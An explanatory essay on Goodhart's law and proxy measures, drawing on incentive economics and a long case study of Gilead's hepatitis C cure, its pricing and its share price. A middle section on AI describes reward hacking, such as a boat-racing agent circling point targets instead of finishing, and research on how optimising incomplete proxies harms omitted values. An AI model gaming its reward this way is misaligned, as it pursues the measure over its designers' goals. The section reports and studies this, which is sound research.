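# Measuring whether an organisation achieves its social mission: share price, revenue and Goodhart's law

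## Why a measure stops tracking the mission it stands for

Many organisations say they exist to achieve a social mission, such as reducing deaths from cancer or making artificial intelligence safe. Success at such missions is hard to measure, so managers, investors and courts tend to look at something easier to count, such as revenue, the share price or a regulator's approval by a certain date. A measure that stands in for a goal is called a proxy. It can track the goal closely for years and then stop tracking it once people's pay, funding or reputation depends on the number. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and AI researchers have more recently begun to study it in their own field.

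### What a share price measures

A drug company's mission might be to cure disease, while its board judges progress by the share price. In textbook theory, the share price reflects the profit that investors expect the company to earn for its shareholders, with later and riskier profits counting for less. Suppose a drug in early development has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the market, where it would earn a single profit of $1 billion ten years from now. The expected profit is $100 million. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year for waiting and bearing the risk, the drug adds roughly $39 million to the company's market value today. A drug with the same expected profit in two years' time would add about $83 million. Neither calculation includes the number of people the drug would cure.

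A drug company's share price still carries some information about health. A drug that does not work seldom sells for long, and investors read trial results closely. But a cure adds to the share price only to the extent that it earns shareholders money. If a patient would pay $50,000 for a treatment that costs $1,000, the patient gets $49,000 of benefit that the share price does not reflect. Nor does it reflect most of the good a drug does after its patent expires and rivals sell cheap copies. A cure can even count against a company, because cured patients stop buying the drug. Investors in the American firm Gilead came to worry about this after the company released its hepatitis C cure.

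Patients who cannot pay are missing for a different reason, which the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They cite the theorem that in perfectly competitive and complete markets, nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Such markets maximise a kind of total welfare, but the total weights people by what they owned at the start. A disease of the very poor therefore gets little weight even when the market works exactly as the theory says. Real markets also fall short of the theory, which assumes that people can trade in every effect on third parties. A company that oversells an antibiotic helps to breed resistant bacteria, and the people who later catch them have no way to charge the company for the harm.

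Boards know most of this and use the price anyway. It costs nothing to obtain, it arrives every trading day, it puts a cancer firm and a vaccine firm on one scale, and a chief executive who dislikes it cannot easily dispute it. To measure health gained, the same board would have to follow patients for years and estimate what would have happened to them without the drug. The finance economists Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, describe the imbalance: in an efficient market the stock price is a usable proxy for shareholder value, while many aspects of social impact are qualitative and the outside agencies that rate them disagree with one another. They also cite research by Bebchuk and Tallarita which found that the vast majority of executive incentives depend on the stock price, although many companies state a purpose beyond shareholder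 value. (Whether the law obliges directors to maximise shareholders' wealth is a separate question.)

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. Central banks had relied on stable statistical relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy. When they targeted particular monetary quantities, those relationships broke down, seemingly most for the quantities they had chosen. Goodhart remarked, half-jokingly, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". The shorter version most people now know is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

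The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law for social statistics, arguably before Goodhart, according to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Campbell held that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more others will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Goodhart's remark covers only the loss of a useful statistic, for example by a central bank, while Campbell's law adds that the measured activity also suffers, as when a school loses some of its teaching.

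Neither law explains how the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. They write G for the true goal and M for the measure, and imagine a regulator who cannot observe G and so accepts only options whose M passes a threshold. Their examples are about wind speeds and school tests, but the mechanisms are just as common in medicine.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever options are selected using a measure that contains error. If M equals G plus random noise, the options with the highest M will on average have had good luck as well as real merit. A company that tries 200 compounds in small trials and carries the best performer forward should expect it to do less well in the next trial. If the real differences between compounds are as large as the noise in the trials, and both follow a bell curve, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average compound is expected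 to be luck.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimising a measure pushes it into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For people with diabetes, lowering high blood sugar protects the eyes and kidneys, but lowering it too far causes hypoglycaemia, which can kill. A doctor could not learn this from records of patients with high blood sugar, because within that range lower is better.

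In causal Goodhart, somebody changes the measure, or a link between it and the goal, without bringing the goal any closer. For example, a falling temperature is a fair sign that a patient is recovering from pneumonia. Paracetamol lowers temperature without killing bacteria, so a hospital ward that gave it to every patient and counted normal temperatures as recoveries would report more recoveries without curing anyone sooner.

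Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. If a health service pays surgeons for low death rates, a surgeon can earn the bonus by operating better or by refusing the sickest patients, and refusing them is easier. Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law in this category. They also include the story, possibly invented, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and found that people had begun to breed them.

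A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the taxonomy's adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that regressional Goodhart does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is partly justified, because Goodhart meant a relationship that breaks under pressure, whereas a measure made of merit plus noise keeps the same relationship to merit throughout. The only mistake is to assume that the winner's merit is as high as its score. The adversarial category is broad, but it matters most for the drug company, because the executives whose pay depends on the share price also decide which projects to drop and what to tell investors.

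The harm from optimising an imperfect measure depends on the size of its worst errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the gap between measure and goal as a random quantity and examines how the correlation between the two changes as one selects for ever higher scores. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further selection is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. It proves that long tails, meaning that very large gaps are fairly common, favour the strong law, because the highest scores are then mostly due to large errors. Share prices of small biotechnology firms, which can double on one announcement, plausibly have errors like this.

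*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same distinction to the training of general-purpose AI systems, with the training objective as the measure and the designers' intention as the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming that the goal and the measure's error are independent. This suits organisations better because the two are seldom independent there. For example, the firm with the most promising drug usually attracts the most hype too.

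### Rewarding one part of a job

So far the mission has been a single quantity, but most work has several parts, and a measure usually captures some of them better than others. The standard analysis is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer hires somebody who divides effort among several tasks, and can pay only for results that show up in some signal. They start from a dispute about American schools. Supporters of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expected it to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covered.

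Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the opponents can be right even when the measure is good and the worker responds strongly to money. In their example, a contractor renovating a home divides his hours between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and working carefully, which she cannot. An hour of either task tires him equally. He does not mind working up to a certain number of hours and wants extra money only beyond that. A job done without any care is worth nothing to the homeowner, even if it is finished on time.

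With a fixed fee, the contractor works as many hours as he is comfortable with and has no reason to prefer one task to the other, so he is willing to split his hours as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, every hour of careful work costs the contractor part of the bonus, so he moves all his hours to speed and the job becomes worthless. Even a small bonus has this effect. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

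The all-or-nothing result follows from the assumption that hours move freely between the tasks. In a milder version, where the measure of the rewarded task contains no noise, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The fraction, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 4 and a unit of unmeasured work is worth 6. If each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best bonus is 4 − (½ × 6) = 1. If it displaces a whole unit, the best bonus is 4 − 6 = −2, so the employer would do better to discourage the measured work, even though it is useful in itself. If doing one task makes the other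 easier, the fraction is negative and the bonus should be above 4. This may be true of sales and research at a drug company whose sales staff bring back what doctors have noticed about side effects.

The evidence in the paper comes from other people's studies of business. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the remainder, while the managers of company-owned restaurants, who did much the same job, typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. The model explains this difference. A franchisee owns the long-term value of the business, so will look after it even with a strong reward for this month's sales. A salaried manager with the same reward might let the place run down. Other explanations could fit the same facts, and Holmstrom and Milgrom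 say only that the evidence is consistent with their theory. They advise giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the remaining tasks to another, with stronger rewards for the person whose results are easier to measure.

### The angle between the measure and the mission

A measure may also register every activity that matters but give each the wrong weight. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), by the economist George Baker, represents this kind of distortion with two arrows. The first arrow has a coordinate for each activity, equal to how much one unit of that activity adds to the mission. The second does the same for the measure. The loss depends on the angle between the two arrows.

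Suppose the drug company's staff divide their effort between research, a₁, and selling existing drugs, a₂. A unit of research adds 3 to the mission and 1 to the measure. A unit of selling adds 1 to the mission and 3 to the measure. Effort costs the staff half the sum of its squares, ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each further unit of an activity is more tiring than the one before. The company pays them b for each point of the measure. They then choose their effort to maximise

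b(a₁ + 3a₂) − ½(a₁² + a₂²),

which gives a₁ = b and a₂ = 3b. Whatever the size of the reward, they do three times as much selling as research. The mission gains 3b + 3b = 6b, the effort costs ½(b² + 9b²) = 5b², and the net gain is 6b − 5b².

| Reward weight b | Measure | Gain to the mission | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
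| 0.9 | 9 | 5.4 | 4.05 | 1.35 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 9.0 | 11.25 | −2.25 |

The net gain peaks at 1.8, when b is 0.6, and turns negative when b is above 1.2. If the company could reward the mission itself, the staff would choose 3 units of research and 1 of selling. The mission would then gain 10 at a cost of 5, for a net gain of 5. The measure rises by the same amount with every step down the table, so a board that saw only that column would have no reason to stop at 0.6 or any other value of b.

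In this example the mission never goes backwards, but the burden of the effort eventually outweighs what it achieves. If each unit of selling instead took 2 away from the mission, the arrows would be more than a right angle apart. The mission would change by 3b − 6b = −3b, so any reward would damage it.

*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that, if staff do not mind risk, the share of the possible gain that a company can still obtain through a distorted measure equals the squared cosine of the angle between the measure and the mission. The two arrows here are about 53 degrees apart, so the cosine is 0.6 and its square is 0.36, which matches the gain of 1.8 out of a possible 5. Random error in the measure does not affect the angle. Audited revenue can be exactly right and still lie 53 degrees from the mission, so more accurate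 accounts will not recover the missing 64 per cent.

Budde also shows where the rule stops working. It assumes that the activities are equally hard for the worker and that doing one makes the other neither easier nor harder. In his counterexample, only one activity matters to the employer, the measure counts both equally, and each activity makes the other easier. Judging by the angle between the arrows, half of the possible gain should survive, but three quarters does, because the worker would have done some of both in any case. He concludes that people's actual effort has to line up with the goal, and that a distorted measure matters only through its effect on that effort. In the same example, if the worker dislikes risk enough, the employer does better with the distorted measure than with the faithful one, because the distorted measure exposes the worker to less risk.

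Chaigneau and colleagues argue that a mission-driven company may have good reason to pay its executives in shares, a practice these models seem to condemn. In their model, a manager divides a fixed budget between profit and impact, and knows better than the board which would make better use of the money. Strong rewards make the manager act on that knowledge. But because the company measures profit well and impact badly, it can offer strong rewards only for profit, and those draw too much of the budget towards profit. Rewards for impact would mostly improve the impact figures rather than the impact itself. The board can correct the imbalance by appointing a manager who cares about impact more than the board does. The manager's concern for impact then limits the effect of the profit rewards, and the rewards keep that concern from taking too much of the budget. On this account, a company that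 declares a social purpose and pays its chief executive heavily in shares is not necessarily greenwashing.

The argument is a serious defence of basing pay on the share price, but a narrower one than it may first appear. It needs a board that wants impact as well as profit and can tell a manager's sincere convictions from professed ones. It also justifies using the price only as an incentive, not as a measure of how the mission is going, since the scheme rests on the premise that the company measures impact badly. Even as an incentive, the scheme has a limit, because in the model a manager with too strong a bias towards impact destroys value.

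### The same problem in AI

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives an AI system a reward function, which awards points for what the system does, and training favours whatever behaviour scores well. Like the employer, the designer has a goal in mind and an imperfect formula for it. In an early case, the AI company OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it collected in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle a group of targets that gave points and never finished the race.

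Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reward function to a contract. A complete contract would state what each side owes in every situation, and lawyers and economists have long known that nobody can write one. The parties cannot foresee everything, careful drafting costs money, and a court cannot verify some of the things they care about. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more or let a judge fill it. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also apply the lesson of the multitask model: if a designer can reward a self-driving car precisely for speed but only crudely for courtesy to other drivers, it may be right to reward speed less than the technology allows.

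People can work under incomplete contracts because outside norms and institutions help fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract didn't mention vases either would walk around it. She knows that a court, her employer or her own conscience would hold her responsible for the damage, so she reads an unwritten term into the contract. They conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function. A company's promise to benefit humanity is like a contract that leaves a great deal unstated, and whether it binds the company depends on who has the standing and the knowledge to fill in the missing terms.

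The comparison is imperfect because a worker has interests of her own, while an AI system in principle has only the goal its designer gave it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that once the designer has fixed a reward function that differs from the true goal, the designer and the system are in conflict much as an employer and a worker are. Later papers have tried to make the analogy more precise. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies it to language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible answer to every possible prompt. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's 2018 paper as mostly a conceptual framework and sets up an optimisation problem that a designer can solve. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask and distortion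 models directly to AI, on the ground that the structure of the measure is unusually transparent there.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives exact conditions under which a partial measure does harm. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes some of the attributes but omits at least one, and the machine maximises the proxy. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because until then the machine can reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

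This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible level might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it becomes one, for every incomplete proxy, under two conditions:

- Going far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or bad. In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states that are at least as good as any given level must be compact.
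- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. For any level of welfare, however low, there is a floor such that if the attribute can sink below it, optimising the proxy eventually takes the person down to that level or lower.

The compactness condition is also necessary. If it fails, a machine can push some incomplete proxy to its limit without permanently lowering welfare. The condition holds whenever diminishing returns are strong enough, meaning that as an attribute increases, the welfare it adds per unit of resources keeps falling towards zero. (The proof also assumes that the attributes contribute separately to welfare and to resource use, and that increasing an attribute always takes more than a negligible amount of resources.) Most things that people value behave roughly like this.

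The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and value the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. The sum is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If the site optimises only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, each of them rises to about 7.1 and the other two fall to zero. The sum of the two measured attributes rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the sum of all four falls from 20 to about 14.1. The paper reports that optimising any two attributes eventually leaves the site worse off than at the start.

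For a company, the condition about floors deserves the most attention, because the law can set a floor. A drug firm that cares only about profit still cannot let safety drop below what the regulator will approve. Where no such rule exists, as with prices for uninsured patients in some countries, the attribute the measure omits can get much worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. If the machine can hold every attribute the proxy omits constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, though it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. The other remedy is to revise the proxy regularly so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the time. This works provided the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of the revisions. If the machine might waste resources, there is no guarantee, and the safest course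 in the worst case is to switch it off at once. When both remedies are used together, the process converges on the best state available. A board that wanted to copy them would set minimum levels for what its measure omits and change the measure before staff had fully adapted to it.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which uses a similar model, suggests that adding more measures to a scorecard will not be enough by itself. It finds a condition under which catastrophic proxies exist even though they depend on every attribute. The drug company's measure had the same defect on a small scale, since it counted both research and selling but weighted them in a way that lost most of the possible gain.

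*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) examines how the effect of pursuing a proxy depends on the agent's capability. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy causes catastrophe unless the designer has specified the proxy in enormous detail, while an agent of limited capability can do some good by pursuing the same flawed proxy. Similarly, in the drug company's table, a modest reward does some good and a large one does harm. The best reward is 0.6, but a board can find it only if it knows the results for the mission as well as the measure.

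## Gilead's hepatitis C cure and its share price

Gilead Sciences, a Californian drug company, launched the first medicines that cured most patients of hepatitis C with few side effects. Its share price rose about sixfold between 2011 and 2015, as the company bought, tested and sold these medicines. Over the next two years the price fell by almost half, although the number of people cured kept rising. In its results for 2014, Gilead (2015) said its mission was to "advance the care of patients suffering from life-threatening diseases worldwide". Progress towards that mission is unusually easy to measure for hepatitis C, because doctors consider a patient cured if tests find no virus in the blood twelve weeks after treatment ends.

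### From public research to a $1,000 pill

Hepatitis C is a virus that spreads through blood and scars the liver over many years. By the mid-2000s about four million Americans and 70 million people worldwide had it. The standard treatment, interferon, often failed and had side effects like those of chemotherapy, so most people who knew they had the disease avoided treatment. In *Capitalizing a Cure* (2023), the physician and sociologist Victor Roy traces how a better treatment came about and who paid for it, starting well before Gilead's involvement.

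In the late 1990s drug companies struggled to test compounds against the hepatitis C virus because nobody could grow it in a laboratory. The virologist Charlie Rice, working with public money, developed a way round this called the replicon and began distributing it in 2001. By then the chemist Ray Schinazi had founded a company, Pharmasset, on Emory University research that two US government agencies had funded. Pharmasset received 16 grants from the National Institutes of Health, and raised about $55 million in venture capital by 2004 and $45 million from its stock market listing in 2007. Its scientist Michael Sofia began work in 2005 on the compound that became sofosbuvir. Pharmasset spent $271 million on research in total, including $62.4 million on that compound.

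Gilead bought Pharmasset in November 2011 for $11.2 billion. Pharmasset had no product on the market and had lost $330 million in its twelve years. Gilead was making good profits from HIV drugs, but its share price had stalled because investors saw little growth ahead. The purchase cost more than Gilead's revenue in 2012, and the company borrowed about half the money. It then took Pharmasset's drug sofosbuvir through the final stage of clinical trials and combined it with a compound of its own. The combination cured more than 90 per cent of trial patients.

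The US Food and Drug Administration approved sofosbuvir in December 2013. Gilead sold it as Sovaldi for $1,000 a pill, or $84,000 for a full course. Harvoni, a combination pill containing sofosbuvir, followed in October 2014 at $94,500. According to Roy, a course costs about $100 to manufacture.

The prospect of profit helped bring the cure about. Without it, Pharmasset's backers would hardly have paid for twelve years of losses, and Gilead would not have risked more than a year's revenue on a drug that could still fail its final trials. The sofosbuvir treatments brought in about $46 billion in their first three years, far more than most drugs ever earn, so investors considering similar companies can see that a cure can be profitable.

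Roy accepts that private money helped, but denies that the price of the drug was a reward for research. In his account, patents turned knowledge that the public had largely paid for into a financial asset. Investors then passed it along in what he calls a relay race, each holding it for much less time than the decade or more the drug took to develop. Each buyer paid for expected sales, which depended on how much health systems could be made to pay, regardless of what the research had cost. Roy calls this influence of financial markets over medicine financialisation. Gilead told the US Senate that it had spent $880.4 million on research into the sofosbuvir treatments, about 2 per cent of the revenue from those treatments over three years.

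The comparison with research costs is a little unfair to investors because it leaves out drugs that failed. If an investor backs ten companies and nine fail, the one success has to cover the losses on the others. Roy has a stronger argument about who collected the reward. Taxpayers took many of the earliest risks, but people who own no shares don't benefit from a rising share price.

### Why sales fell as the cure succeeded

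Gilead's accounts show how differently a cure and a lifelong treatment behave. The figures are worldwide sales in billions of dollars.

| Year | Hepatitis C drugs | HIV drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 2014 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| 2015 | 19.1 | 11.1 |
| 2016 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| 2017 | 9.1 | 13.0 |
| 2018 | 3.7 | 14.6 |
| 2022 | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| 2025 | 1.3 | 20.8 |

(The HIV column includes some other antiviral drugs up to 2016. The hepatitis C figure for 2025 covers only Epclusa, a later sofosbuvir combination, and its generic version.)

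Curing hepatitis C reduced the number of patients left to treat. Many people had put off interferon for years and sought treatment as soon as Sovaldi appeared, so the first two years of sales drew on a long backlog. Cured patients usually needed no more treatment and could no longer infect anyone else, which removed some future customers. Patients with HIV, by contrast, have to keep taking their drugs. By 2018 the list price of Gilead's leading HIV treatments was over $30,000 a year, so at list prices a patient with HIV brought in as much revenue in a little over three years as a hepatitis C patient did from a single course of Harvoni.

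Competitors arrived while the backlog was shrinking. AbbVie had a rival treatment on sale from December 2014. Merck then priced its own, Zepatier, at $54,600 for twelve weeks, well below Harvoni, as BioPharma Dive reported. In 2017 AbbVie introduced an eight-week cure at $26,400. Gilead responded to such pressure with bigger discounts, and rebates and other deductions across all its products rose from 23 per cent of gross sales in 2014 to 40 per cent in 2016. Courses of treatment also became shorter. When hepatitis C sales fell by more than half in 2018, Gilead cited lower prices and volumes, which it attributed to competition and fewer patients starting treatment.

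Gilead's share price began to fall while its profits were still high. Roy gives the price as $19 when Gilead bought Pharmasset (a caption in his book gives $11) and $122 in June 2015. By late January 2017 it was below $70, although Gilead had made $13.5 billion in the previous year, more than four times its profit in the year before the launch. Investors wanted to know what would replace the hepatitis C business. John Milligan, then the chief executive, told a conference in September 2016 that the business was still "great economically" but "doesn't lead to the continuous growth that you would want". He said the company would look to HIV for growth.

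In April 2018 analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs drew a general lesson from Gilead for companies working on gene therapies. Their note became notorious for one question, which CBS News used in its headline, *Goldman Sachs Asks 'Is Curing Patients A Sustainable Business Model?'*. The analyst Salveen Richter wrote that one-shot cures had tremendous value for patients and society but could be a problem for companies that wanted "sustained cash flow". According to the note, a cure for an infectious disease also reduces the number of people who can pass the infection on. WHYY's *Are financial incentives holding back cures?* quotes a more positive passage, which calls such cures a "long awaited optimization of science". The bank was advising investors about cash flow, and much of the anger at the note came from people who read it as advice to stop curing patients.

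The note correctly forecast that Gilead's hepatitis C sales would fall below $4 billion in 2018; they came to $3.7 billion. (CBS gives the 2015 starting point as $12.5 billion, apparently for the United States alone.) The note's explanation was less complete. According to World Health Organization estimates that Roy cites, about five million people worldwide had received one of the new cures by the end of 2018, from Gilead or another manufacturer, and about 71 million still had the disease. Gilead's sales had therefore fallen by four-fifths when only about one infected person in fifteen had received treatment. The company had run short of patients whose insurers or governments would pay its prices.

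### Who had to wait for treatment

In the United States, the people most likely to wait were on Medicaid, the state-run public insurance for people on low incomes. Many states paid for the drugs only once a patient's liver disease was advanced. Two clinicians in the Indian Health Service, which serves Native Americans, described having to tell patients that early treatment prevents serious liver damage, but that they would not qualify for treatment until they had such damage.

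Fortune (2015) reported that more than 700,000 people on Medicaid had hepatitis C and that the vast majority were still waiting for treatment in 2015. In 2014, Medicaid programmes spent over $1 billion on Sovaldi to treat less than 2.4 per cent of their hepatitis C patients, according to a Senate press release reprinted in IP-Watch's *US Congressional Study Finds Excessive Profit Seeking in USD84K Hepatitis Drug Sovaldi* (2015). Based on these figures, treatment cost roughly $60,000 a patient, and treating all 700,000 at that price would have cost about $42 billion.

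Those numbers come from the Senate Finance Committee's *The Price of Sovaldi and Its Impact on the U.S. Health Care System* (2015), the report of an 18-month investigation led by senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Charles Grassley, a Republican. The most damaging finding was that Gilead knew from its own analysis that a lower price would allow more people to get treatment (Los Angeles Times, *Report says Sovaldi drug maker Gilead was focused on profits, not patients*, 2015). The senators also concluded that the price did not reflect the cost of research and development. Wyden accused the company of setting Sovaldi's price high so that it could charge even more for Harvoni.

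A company can have good commercial reasons to ignore such an analysis. If halving the price of a cure led to 50% more people being cured, revenue would still fall by 25%. A board that judged the decision by the share price would keep the higher price. Executives who held a lot of shares, as Gilead's did, would do the same.

Gilead told Healio (2016) that it had been cooperative and transparent with the senators but respectfully disagreed with the findings. Elsewhere it argued that the new price was only a modest increase for a much better drug, since earlier hepatitis C regimens had cost more than $70,000 and cured far fewer people. Few American insurers paid the list price, and Gilead pointed to substantial discounts for public and private insurers and a programme to help patients obtain the drugs. Gilead executive Gregg Alton said the discussion should be about value because each cure could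 spare a health system the cost of hospital stays and liver transplants. Roy heard a public health official cite a study that found the drugs would be cost-effective even at $1.4 million.

As that last figure shows, the weakness of the argument from value is that a treatment can be worth its price to each patient and still cost more than a state has available to treat them all in one year. The high price also comes out of today's budget, while the savings on transplants come twenty years later and often go to a different insurer.

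Gilead's defenders are right that price was only one obstacle to treatment. Texas was still refusing most Medicaid requests for hepatitis C drugs in 2018, after AbbVie had brought the list price of a cure down to $26,400. About 1.5 million Americans with the disease were undiagnosed in 2016, and a lower drug price would not have identified them. Clinics also had to reach people who inject drugs, many of whom have little contact with doctors.

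Gilead charged much less outside rich countries. In 2014 it voluntarily licensed the treatments to 91 low-income countries, though it excluded dozens of middle-income countries. In Egypt about nine million people, a tenth of the population, had chronic hepatitis C. Many of the infections originated from unsterile needles used in a public health campaign in the 1960s and 1970s. Egypt refused Gilead a patent, and Gilead agreed to sell the drug there for about $900 a course. The lower price allowed the government to start a national testing and treatment programme, which Roy describes as on course to halve prevalence by 2023. Gilead could still make a profit at $900, but when analysts asked how Egypt would affect revenue, an executive told them to expect little per patient because it was a public health initiative.

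Egypt was among the most important markets for Gilead's mission, but sales of the drug there hardly affected the share price. Wider access raised the share price only where it raised revenue, and according to Gilead's own analysis, the most profitable policy in the United States was to treat fewer people.

### What the fall in the share price measured

Since a share price depends on expected future profit, it can fall after a success even when nothing has gone wrong. For example, a company whose only product is a cure might expect to earn $10 billion this year, $6 billion next year, $3 billion the year after and then nothing. Ignoring the discount for later profits, the company is worth $19 billion today. If it pays out this year's $10 billion to its owners, it will be worth $9 billion in a year. Its share price will have more than halved, even though the owners have been paid and the patients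 are well. On this view, Gilead's share price fell because investors correctly forecast a shrinking market, so the fall is not evidence that the cure failed.

The defence is right about the mistake, but it does not fully describe what happened to Gilead. If investors had foreseen the whole decline in June 2015, the price would already have reflected it, and the shares should then have lost roughly what shareholders received in cash. Gilead's dividends in 2015 and 2016 came to about $3 a share, while the price fell by more than $50. Most of the fall must therefore have come from investors revising their expectations of hepatitis C sales or of what would follow them.

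Some of the news that disappointed investors was good for patients, such as cheaper treatments from rivals. Other news was bad for patients, such as Gilead's expectation that fewer people would start treatment each year even though many did not yet know they had the disease. Both kinds of news lowered the share price by reducing expected profit, so a board could not have used the price alone to judge progress against hepatitis C.

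Gilead could have counted cures instead. By mid-2017 it estimated that treatments based on sofosbuvir had reached 1.5 million people, and the cure rate was above 90 per cent. Between 2011 and 2015 the share price and the number of cures rose together, which may have made the price look like a fair proxy. After that they moved in opposite directions. Like the measure in George Baker's model of distorted incentives, the share price had given the wrong weights to the company's activities from the start, so it could diverge from the number of cures without anyone manipulating it. The error became visible only after the most profitable patients had received treatment.

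The shares have since recovered. InTickers' *Gilead Sciences, Inc. (GILD) Stock Analysis* gave a price of $156.04 in late October 2026, and the financial journalist Stefan Sommer (2026), in *Gilead Sciences*, reported a record high in November. Hepatitis C drugs contributed little to the record. In the first quarter of 2026 Gilead reported higher revenue, mainly from HIV and other drugs, while its hepatitis C sales were still falling.

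Roy thinks this could harm future research. He calls the loss of customers to a cure the "patient cliff", after the "patent cliff", the sudden drop in sales when a patent expires. He argues that after hepatitis C, pressure for growth led Gilead to raise the prices of its HIV drugs regularly, extend its patents on them and spend more than $40 billion on acquisitions between 2017 and 2020. He also quotes a business analyst who thought that a cure for HIV could harm Gilead in the long run. A company does have an incentive to avoid a cure that would end its existing sales, but it is much harder to show that one has abandoned a cure for this reason. A rival with no HIV sales to lose would have a strong reason to develop a cure, and the hepatitis C cure was itself profitable.

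### Paying by subscription

Several governments have tried paying drug manufacturers a fixed fee for an agreed period, however many patients they treat. This arrangement is called a subscription, or sometimes the "Netflix model". Australia made the best-known agreement in 2015, when it promised Gilead and other manufacturers one billion Australian dollars, about 766 million US dollars, for unlimited hepatitis C treatment. The cost per patient would be about 38,000 US dollars if Australia treated 20,000 people, and less than 8,000 if it treated 100,000.

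Under such a contract, the state has already paid the fee and wastes money unless it finds people to treat, whereas paying by the course would let it save money by turning patients away. The company's income during the agreed period no longer depends on the number of patients, so it loses nothing when a cure prevents new infections. Gilead had a reason to accept because Australia had previously capped the number of people it would treat, which also capped the company's revenue.

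The early results were encouraging. Roy cites an Australian research institute that projected the country would eliminate the virus by 2026, four years before the World Health Organization's target date. He also cites an estimate that Australia saved nearly 5 billion US dollars compared with treating the same number of people at Gilead's earlier price. That estimate overstates the savings, because Australia would never have treated so many people at the earlier price. Australia also stopped rationing the drugs, which is better evidence of the scheme's success.

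Louisiana and Washington signed similar agreements in 2019. By then governments could make Gilead and AbbVie compete for their contracts, so the effect of the subscription is hard to separate from that of ordinary price competition. A government facing a single patent holder would have had less bargaining power over the fee.

A subscription also leaves the buyer to count how many people are cured. The manufacturer receives the same fee whether the state treats every patient or none, so the benefit depends on clinics testing people and bringing them in for treatment.

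## Cancer drug trials and the pull towards quick results

Doctors can tell within twelve weeks of treatment whether a hepatitis C patient is free of the virus. A company may have to follow patients for ten years or more to show that a drug prevents cancer or keeps an early tumour from becoming fatal. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examined whether this wait leads companies to neglect such drugs. In the five years before the article, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved eight new drugs for lung cancer, all for patients with the most advanced disease. The lung cancer drug Avastin extended typical survival from 10.3 months to 12.3. The FDA had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer.

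### How long trials use up a patent

An American patent lasts 20 years from the filing date. Drug companies file soon after discovering a compound, because a rival might otherwise patent it first. The trials come later, so each extra year of testing leaves the company one less year to sell the drug without competition from cheap copies.

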